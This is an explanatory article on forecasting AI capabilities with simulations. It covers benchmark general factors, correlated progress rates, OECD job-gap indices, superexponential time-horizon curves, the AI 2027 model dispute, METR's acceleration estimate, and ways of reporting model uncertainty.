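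In AI models, the general factor usually accounts for more of the variation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an early study, found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the results of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The same method produced the PC-1 score in the backtests described earlier, and it can extract further components from the variation that the first leaves unexplained. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming.

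Later studies used newer tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which was limited to benchmarks created since 2023, found that one factor accounts for only about half of the variation.

The percentage depends heavily on which models a study includes. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that such figures are higher when the models' release dates vary widely. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

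There is also evidence that models' ability profiles are uneven. After the general component, Epoch AI found a second, borderline one, on which models scored higher if they were good at long computer tasks and lower if they were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Chance could have produced a component that weak, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

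The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Only four models in the later group had complete results, so this is a hint at most. When he removed the general factor, the tests in his five-benchmark set formed two groups, one including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other including school arithmetic and writing short programs.

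All of these studies use tests that a model takes on a computer. Even if a general factor explained 90% of the variance in scores, that would tell us nothing about robot hands and very little about social interaction, which most benchmarks don't require.

### Being good at both, and speeding up together

The studies above show that a model that is good at one thing is usually good at another. A simulation needs to know something else, whether years of unusually fast progress in one ability are also years of unusually fast progress in another. An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose one leading model comes out each year, with these scores:

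| Year | Score in A | Gain in A | Score in B | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The correlation between the two scores across the five models is 0.94, so a factor analysis would find a very strong general factor. But the correlation between their yearly gains is −1, because B gains less in the years when A gains more. Both scores rise over time, which is enough to make them correlate across models.

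Krakauer partly deals with this by subtracting a straight-line trend from each benchmark. This lowers the general factor's share of the variation from 90% to 77% in his sample of 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. The 77% still isn't a correlation between rates of progress, because strong and weak models come out at the same time. On his general scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scores 58 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which came out four months later, scores 0. OpenAI had a better model than Meta in 2023, and that difference shows up on every test whether or not the abilities speed up together. Using 0.77 or 0.9 as the correlation between rates would therefore be a mistake.

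Ruan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the rates. Within each family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2 in its three sizes, the main components rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. More computation improved several abilities at once. If computation grows more slowly than expected, all of these abilities should improve more slowly, and a shared factor represents this common slowdown. This is a good reason to give abilities tested in text a loading well above zero on that factor. But computation is only one cause of progress, and a new training method may help mathematics much more than writing.

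Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which have different consequences here. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so any improvement helps everywhere. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them because customers want them all. Test scores look about the same either way. Epoch AI thinks the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and that companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence.

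The rates in a simulation could be highly correlated in both cases. In the contingent case, the shared factor is mostly money. A boom funds progress on every ability and a crash slows it, so progress on abilities with nothing else in common still speeds up and slows down together. But that correlation would disappear if companies concentrated on a few abilities, for example on AI research because it speeds up everything else. A correlation measured in the past could then be wrong for the years when progress is fastest.

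The broadest data on actual work also suggest general improvement. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of job task. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025. Newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks, which is evidence that progress was broad across task lengths. However, one change over 15 months can't show whether the rates of progress in different abilities vary together.

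Abilities at very different levels can still advance at related rates. In METR's figures from mid-2025, the time horizon for simulated robotics was 76 times shorter than the one for software, but it had been doubling at about the same pace.

### Estimating the loadings

The direct way to estimate the correlation between two abilities' rates of progress is to measure both abilities every year and correlate their yearly gains. At present this gives almost no information. Even with yearly rates for all seven years since 2019 and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.9. Quarterly rates would provide more data points, but errors in the test scores would make up a larger share of each quarter's apparent gain.

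So for now the loadings have to be partly a judgement, and experts can give one without knowing any statistics. The forecaster asks: "Suppose language improves faster than your median forecast. How likely is it that manipulation also improves faster than your median?" If the answer is *q*, the correlation is

$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi(q - \tfrac12)\big)$$

An answer of 50% means no correlation, two in three means 0.5, and 80% means 0.81.

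Three such correlations are enough to find three loadings. Suppose the experts' answers imply correlations of 0.72 for language and problem solving, 0.36 for language and manipulation, and 0.32 for problem solving and manipulation. The squared loading for language is then 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for problem solving and 0.4 for manipulation. Nine abilities form 36 pairs, far more than are needed to find nine loadings, so the extra correlations can be used to check whether one shared factor reproduces all 36. If it doesn't, the pairs that fit worst show where a second factor belongs.

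The experts' answers may be no better than their other forecasts, so the loadings should vary between runs too. The forecaster should make one draw per run that sets the loadings for all abilities. Drawing each loading separately would let the high and low values partly cancel out, and the joint probability would look more certain than it is.

### From abilities to jobs

The main practical use of a joint simulation is to study jobs, because most jobs need several abilities. OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher adapting lessons to different students. This task needs level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. In late 2024, AI was at levels 3, 2 and 2 respectively. AI would need to reach all three required levels to automate the task fully, and reaching only some of them would suggest that people and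 AI would share the work. In the OECD's scenario of continued progress to 2030, AI reaches the required level in problem solving but not in language or social interaction.

In May 2026 the OECD extended this comparison to whole occupations. Its AI Capability Gap Index compares what AI can do on the nine scales with what each of about 900 occupations requires. A lower value means AI is closer to meeting all of an occupation's requirements. The values below come from InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) and Il Foglio's *In Italia c'è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell'AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026).

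| Group of occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sport and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Law | 5.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry workers score at or near zero. If the index still relies on the ratings from late 2024, the true gaps are now smaller. The OECD stresses that a small gap does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' decisions, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

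The OECD also considered what would happen if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level. High exposure would then spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. This thought experiment raises the cognitive abilities together, as if their correlation were 1. With any lower correlation, only some of the abilities would rise in many runs, and AI would still fall short of what occupations that need all of them require.

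A single total also hides which abilities make up the gap. Two jobs can both have a gap of 3, one because it needs one more level in each of three abilities and the other because it needs three more levels in manipulation alone. Correlation between abilities matters a lot for the first job but not at all for the second. A simulation should therefore keep the nine required levels for each occupation, compare them with the nine simulated levels in every run, and count the occupations for which AI meets every requirement. With the loadings from the program above, a job that needs three cognitive abilities, each with an even chance of meeting the requirement, passes in 35% of runs. If manipulation replaces one of the three, the job passes in 26%.

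The OECD's index is a snapshot, so it doesn't give rates of progress. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) links progress on benchmarks of language, reasoning, vision and mixed media to 52 human abilities, and uses these to calculate how exposed each occupation is. The abilities come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, whose job requirements the OECD also uses. A dated trend for each ability is much closer to what a simulation needs than a snapshot. However, only 21 of the 52 abilities are cognitive, and the progress of language models is poor evidence of progress in the others, such as manual dexterity, stamina and night vision.

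Methods of this kind can also create correlation that isn't there. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*, link 383 benchmarks to O*NET's abilities, skills and areas of knowledge by comparing the wording of their descriptions. Two abilities with similar descriptions will be linked to much the same benchmarks, so their scores will rise together even if the real abilities don't. The paper's benchmark data also cover only 2023 to 2025, so each ability has three yearly values and two yearly gains. With only two points, the correlation between two abilities' gains is always exactly 1 or −1, unless either ability gains the same amount in both years.

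The study by Mertens and colleagues shows how easily such comparisons can leave out physical abilities. The models had their highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair jobs, compared with 49.8% in legal work. But the researchers had excluded purely physical tasks, so the models were presumably doing the paperwork and diagnosis for those jobs.

### Robots and the shared factor

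The most important open question about the loadings is probably whether physical abilities follow cognitive ones. The OECD lists firefighters and anaesthetists among the workers whose jobs require abilities furthest beyond those of current AI, partly because they need dexterity in unpredictable surroundings.

The results from 2026 are impressive but narrow. Gemini Robotics 2.5 had a 96% success rate on the Mercedes-Benz production lines. At that rate, a robot that handles 500 parts a shift would fail about 20 times, and someone would have to fix each failure. The setting also resembles the OECD's level 2 for manipulation, which covers varied shapes in controlled spaces. Claude Fable 5.2 can already solve open problems in physics, so the gap between the levels for thinking and for handling objects is still wide, and may have grown.

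The same model could also control robots without training for the task, which is a reason to expect a closer link in future. When a general model plans a robot's actions, better reasoning should improve the robot without separate research. This applies more to robotic intelligence, which includes planning and coping with new surroundings, than to manipulation, which also depends on fingers, motors and a sense of touch. Robotic intelligence could reasonably have a loading of perhaps 0.6, with manipulation left at 0.4, but these are guesses.

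The link may also work with a delay. A company can give every user a better language model in a day, but it takes longer to build better robots, install them and collect data from their mistakes. A burst of progress in AI research in 2027 might not reach warehouses until 2029. The correlation between cognitive and physical progress would then be low in yearly data but higher over a decade, so a forecaster who relied on yearly data would set the loading too low for a long-range simulation.

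For many physical jobs, whether abilities advance together matters less than how fast manipulation advances. If manipulation has only a 10% chance of reaching the level an electrician needs by some date, AI has at most a 10% chance of meeting all the job's requirements by then, however quickly the other eight abilities advance.

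## Will the rate of progress stay the same?

In most of the examples so far, the program draws a rate of progress for each ability and keeps it fixed for the whole run. This makes little difference in a forecast for next year, but in a forecast for the 2030s, a small steady change in the rate can affect the result more than the starting rate does.

### One formula for three shapes

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes *D* months, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

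$$T = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes *D* months, so growth is exponential and *T* is *nD* (the formula doesn't work here because it would divide zero by zero). Growth is superexponential if *r* is below 1 and slower than exponential if *r* is above 1.

In the earlier software example, the horizon starts at 137 minutes in mid-2025, with a doubling time of 7 months, and must double 6.19 times to reach 10,000 minutes. That takes 43 months if the doubling time stays at 7 months, 34 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 95 months if each takes 30% more.

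On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into *D*/(1 − *r*) months, which is 70 months here. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in the spring of 2031, so the curve can describe progress only for a while. The horizon would become infinite in the same month if it had started at one second instead of 137 minutes. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the horizon grows without limit but never becomes infinite.

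A simulation can draw *r* along with the doubling time:

```
D      = 7 * exp(0.3 * standard_normal())
r      = exp(0.1 * standard_normal())
n      = log2(10000 / 137)
months = D * (1 - r**n) / (1 - r)
```

Here *r* lies between 0.88 and 1.14 in 80% of runs. With *D* fixed at 7 months, the variation in *r* alone gives an 80% interval of 32 to 62 months, almost as wide as the 29 to 64 months that came from uncertainty about the doubling time. With both uncertain, the interval is roughly 26 to 73 months.

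*r* matters even more for more distant targets. In Hobbs and colleagues' sensitivity check of their Progress Accelerates scenario, AI reaches the scenario's time horizon in 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each is 3% faster, and in 2037 if the doubling time stays constant. All three dates fit the formula with a first doubling of 7 months and a target about 20 doublings away. For AI to get there by mid-2030, as the scenario supposes, each doubling would have to take about 10% less time than the last.

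### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known dispute about the shape of AI progress also centres on the figure of ten percent. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks. The project accompanied the story with a simulation of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. None of the writers had 2027 as their median date, but they argued that it was plausible.

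Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters for the simulation, which came in two versions. The simpler version extended the time horizon at 80% success, starting at 15 minutes with a median doubling time of 4.5 months, until it reached a target. Jurkovic set the target at a month and a half of work and Lifland at 10 years. Each gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Lifland's target was about 16 doublings away, which would take six years at a constant doubling time and three if the doublings shortened. The program then sped up every run to account for AI speeding up AI research, so even the runs labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

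The authors preferred the second version. It started from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. It then extended the time horizon to a lower target and added months for each remaining difference between benchmark tasks and real work, such as the size of the code base. At the median estimates, these additions came to about two years.

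In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of both versions, based on the code as well as the write-up. He mainly criticized the superexponential curve. The forecasters had given most inputs a range but fixed *r* at 0.9 in every superexponential run, although few inputs had more effect on the result. The odd property described above also appeared when a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 36 doublings further back. The median arrival date moved only to 2035.

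The authors gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its pretraining finished, while newer models took about a month. Titotal pointed out that this counts against acceleration, because if the older models existed long before their release dates, progress from old to new models took longer than those dates suggest. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

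Another reason was that long tasks may differ from one another less than short ones. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from an hour to a week requires planning, debugging and keeping track of earlier decisions. Titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. Neither side had measurements to support its view.

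The authors also considered, but were not convinced by, the argument that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon because no task would be too long for it. METR grades AI against a fixed standard of success rather than against human performance, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. If an AI system's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon is finite.

Titotal then ran the model backwards and found that, with Jurkovic's settings, it had AI progress in 2025 already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. In the second version, titotal found that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores had no effect on the results, because the forecasters had entered their own dates instead. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's own interval ran from September 2025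 to January 2031.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes he had found and promised to correct the write-up. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build something better. Lifland at first wrote that the critique would not move his median much, then edited this to say that it might. His updated model, prepared before the critique came out, put a range on *r* and moved the median of his preferred version to 2030. But it also raised the probability of growth eventually becoming superexponential to about 90%, which titotal found even harder to justify.

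The later AI Futures Model replaced both versions, but its results still depend on the same assumption. When a reader set later doublings to be no easier than earlier ones, the model's Automated Coder did not arrive until 2042.

Part of the dispute can now be checked. In spring 2026 METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 3.6 doublings above the 15 minutes where the simulation began. Without research feedback, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months from April 2025 reaches that level in August 2026, and the superexponential curve reaches it in June. METR's original seven-month doubling time would have taken until May 2027. Titotal had objected to using the recent, faster rate instead of the long-run one, because it might be a temporary bump. Using the faster rate was right, even though METR's change of tasks may explain some of the measurement's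 lead over the forecasts. The result is almost no evidence that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because the two curves were only two months apart at that level.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more systematic test. It covers four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and scored their predictions for the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process.

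Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

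If two straight lines describe progress correctly, the acceleration happened once, and a forecaster should use the newer, faster rate and keep *r* at 1. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not choose between them.

All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that other tasks may not have accelerated. This is a reason to draw a separate *r* for each kind of ability when simulating several, and not to apply the acceleration measured in software to social interaction or manipulation.

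It is also easy to detect an acceleration that did not happen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used artificial data to test a method for detecting accelerations. Under moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average when the rate had not changed. If you initially think there is a 30% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, a reported acceleration should raise that only to 53%, even if the method never misses a real one. On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast. That is several months before the first reasoning models, so it may not be the same change that Epoch AI later found.

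The strongest evidence for a further acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the twofold speed-up discussed earlier. METR estimates that Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes a year of reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration.

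That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A simulation of the best systems from any company should probably use a ratio closer to 1.4.

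Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

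Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up the research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The cause matters for *r* because a new training method raises the rate only once, but if AI systems are doing more of the research, each improvement helps produce the next and doubling times should keep getting shorter. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the present speed-up to AI, but thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

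Released models alone show much less acceleration. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for late 2026. That is about 3.3 doublings in 15 months, or one every four and a half months, close to METR's rate for the whole period since 2023. The Indian Express reports that METR's study also includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks the internal models rule out the possibility, mentioned earlier, of a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

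The jump shows how risky it is to infer a rate from one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's index score into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That is 2.86 doublings, or one every three weeks, and nobody has suggested that this rate continued. Todd's later estimate for the best available models is less than half as long, so either the conversion was too high or his estimate is too low.

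A total can also grow at an accelerating rate when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of frontier AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. This kind of acceleration ends once the faster-growing company makes up nearly all of the revenue.

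Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models would work in the same way. The trend in the best system's ability bends upwards when a faster-improving method overtakes an old one, then follows a straight line again. A forecaster who projected continued acceleration would be assuming that even faster-improving methods will keep arriving.

### Limits and S-curves

The main reason to expect a slowdown is that the inputs can't keep growing at their present pace. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computation used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and the amount of data has grown 2.6-fold each year. Five more years at that pace would require about 120 times as much data as now. The estimates described earlier put the limits on power and chips near the end of the decade, and the limit on money around 2031. Faster growth would reach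 these limits sooner. If revenue kept growing eightfold a year, it would pass $100 trillion in early 2030.

A limit on computation would slow progress without stopping it. If growth in computation fell from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year in the earlier example, effective compute would grow 3.75-fold a year instead of about 11-fold. On a scale where each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, the rate of progress would fall by 45%, and a doubling that took 4 months would take a little over 7. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers also need chips for the experiments that improve the algorithms.

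One of these limits should already have taken effect. Companies at first used only a small part of their total computation to train models to reason, so they could increase that part very quickly. Once it approaches the total, it can grow only as fast as the total. The OECD paper predicted this slowdown by 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up until October 2026. If growth in this kind of training did slow, something else made up for it.

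Hobbs and colleagues also describe a limit that more chips would not remove. Some researchers think AI systems mostly memorise and recombine what they have seen, and that their vast knowledge hides poor reasoning. If so, these systems would eventually stop improving without a different method. Hobbs and colleagues call this view disputed. It has become harder to defend now that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics and physics.

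If there is a ceiling, progress follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. Let *E* be the horizon that an exponential trend would give and *K* the ceiling. The simplest S-curve is

$$H = \frac{E}{1 + E/K}$$

When the exponential trend is at a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it. The gap grows to a full doubling only when the trend reaches the ceiling, and by then the real horizon is half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 hours, a measured horizon of 16 hours is only a quarter of a doubling below the trend. That gap is far too small to notice, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone was nearly four doublings wide.

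For the same reason, fitting an S-curve to early data is not a reliable way to find the ceiling. Titotal tried this with the RE-Bench scores in the *AI 2027* write-up, and the curve implied that AI was already close to the highest score it would ever reach. He didn't believe this and meant it as a warning. The best score nearly doubled during 2025. *AI 2027* had avoided the problem by fixing the ceiling at 2.0, well above its estimate of 1.5 for the best human. It reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates, but a ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched the best human.

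Titotal also drew an S-curve through METR's time horizons at 80% success, with a ceiling of 10 hours that he chose arbitrarily. It fitted the data available in mid-2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. An S-curve with a 10-hour ceiling would be only about half a doubling below the exponential at that point, by the formula above, so METR's measurements can't yet rule out even a ceiling that low.

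### Telling the curves apart

The formula at the start of this section shows why several years of data can fit all three shapes. The table gives the time horizon for software, starting at 137 minutes with a first doubling that takes 7 months.

| Time since start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 30% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours | 6.8 hours |
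| 2 years | 36 hours | 25 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 years | 264 hours | 81 hours | 27 hours |
| 5 years | 830,000 hours | 870 hours | 66 hours |

After one year, the three curves give horizons within about an hour of each other, too close for any existing test to separate. After two years, the highest is about two and a half times the lowest, still within the error bars for a single model. After five years, one curve gives a horizon of a week and a half of full-time work and another gives about 400 working years. Forecasters who wait for enough data to tell the curves apart will therefore have their answer too late to use it in the forecast.

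More flexible curves don't help, because they can fit the same data and still give very different forecasts. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Successive doubling times are a better guide to whether progress is speeding up or slowing down than the fit of the whole curve. Suppose the doubling time is now 4 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the second takes 3.6 months, which is too close to 4 to tell apart, but the sixth takes 2.4 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time, the sixth takes 6.4 months. Those differences are large enough to measure, and six doublings take only about two years at a constant rate.

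Either a one-off acceleration or superexponential growth could produce a doubling in 2.4 months. Later doublings would also take 2.4 months after a one-off acceleration, but would keep getting shorter under superexponential growth. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the rate of progress has risen twice since early 2024. A third rise in 2027, again without faster growth in computation, would be good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. If the rate stayed at its new level, the two earlier rises would seem more likely to have come from separate improvements in training.

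A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or money should show up in chip orders, power connections and investment before it shows up in test scores. Flat test scores alone are weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR's measured time horizon would level off near 16 hours, the limit of its present tasks, even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

Public data could also mislead, because progress will appear to slow down if companies hold their best models back for longer and to speed up if they shorten the delay. To tell whether AI progress or release policy had changed, outsiders would need to know when models finished training, and companies rarely publish those dates.

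## How the uncertainty should be reported

Nobody yet knows whether doubling times will shrink, hold steady or lengthen, so a forecaster who simulates only one of these cases leaves out much of the uncertainty. The random draws cover parameter uncertainty, but not structural uncertainty about which formula is right, unless the forecaster adds it to the simulation.

The software example shows how much this can matter. The target is again a time horizon of 10,000 minutes, up from 137 minutes in mid-2025. The first doubling takes about 7 months, with a spread of 0.3. The table gives the number of months until AI reaches the target.

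| Formula | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| Constant doubling time | 29 | 43 | 64 |
| Each doubling 30% longer | 65 | 95 | 140 |

Each row gives a correct 80% interval if its formula is right, but the top and bottom intervals don't overlap. A reader who saw only the middle row wouldn't know that arrival after ten years was possible.

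The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same problem when it began to accept Monte Carlo estimates of the risks from pollution. Its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) warns that standard data analysis tends to understate uncertainty because it considers only random error within a data set. The bootstrap by Kwa and colleagues is an example. Using newer tasks and only the models released since 2024, METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days, far below the bootstrap's 95% interval.

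Changing the model can also move a forecast further than new data does, as happened when the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025.

### Showing rival models

The simplest remedy is to run several models and report every result. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026, after METR's estimate for Anthropic surprised them. They used six methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

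| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
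| Employees' reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods are not independent. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic. If that company's progress is unusual or hard to measure, several dates will be wrong in the same direction. None of the methods starts from Naam's argument that AI agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Readers would learn more from a model that did than from another extrapolation of the same data.

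### Weighting models into one distribution

For readers who need a single probability, the forecaster can give each formula a weight and have the program pick one at random, using those weights, at the start of each run. In the software example, if the constant doubling time has a weight of 50% and the other two formulas have 25% each, the median is 46 months and the 80% interval is 28 to 103 months. That interval is more than twice as wide as the one from a constant doubling time alone.

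Averaging the three rows of the table with the same weights gives an interval of only 37 to 79 months. This is too narrow because averaging removes the disagreement between the formulas, so the average of the three 90th percentiles is not the 90th percentile of the combined runs.

The result depends on the weights, which are partly a matter of judgement. If the slowest formula's weight falls from 25% to 10%, the upper end of the interval falls from 103 to 75 months. Past forecasts can help set the weights. If two models start with equal weights, and one gave a 4% probability to an event that then happened while the other gave it 20%, Bayes' rule makes the second model five times as credible, so the weights become 17% and 83%.

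Even a small weight on a rival model matters when the main model gives an extreme answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that would have to happen before AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave each a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, but argued that their steps were necessary and that they had accounted for how the steps depended on each other.

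Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chain of steps behind the 0.4% estimate is the wrong model, and that the probability would then be 30%, which is within the range held by the judges of the contest the paper was entered in. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.4%, more than eight times the original estimate. To keep it below 1%, one would have to be about 98% sure that the chain of steps is the right model.

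The AI Futures Project uses weights and manual adjustments. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each weighted three ways of setting the threshold for full coding automation, with the most weight on coding uplift. All three feed into the same simulation, so the weights account for uncertainty about the threshold but not about the rest of the model.

The model gave a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this too confident and published 60% and 80%. His adjustment has about the same effect as giving 11–14% weight to an unspecified rival model in which the milestone comes after 2035.

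Halstead built his doubts about the model into the simulated time from full coding automation to AI that outperforms top experts. The model leaves out the automation of chip production, so for each run he randomly limited this period to two, five or ten years, or set no limit. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case the model misses bottlenecks. Other people can examine and change these rules more easily than an adjustment made by feel.

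Moving the median is riskier than widening the interval, because the forecaster has to know which way the model is wrong. Lifland's *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he published a median of 2030 to allow for unknown errors. A year ago he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027, so the unadjusted date may be closer.

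### When sources disagree about an input

Forecasters face a similar problem when published estimates of one input conflict. Tadepalli needed a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency and found four conflicting estimates. He states them as continuous rates, so 1.17 means growth by a factor of $e^{1.17}$, or 3.2, per year. The spreads in the table are standard deviations of the logarithm of the rate, calculated from each source's own interval.

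| What the source measures | Rate | Weight | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| Training computation for a fixed performance in language | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0.29 |
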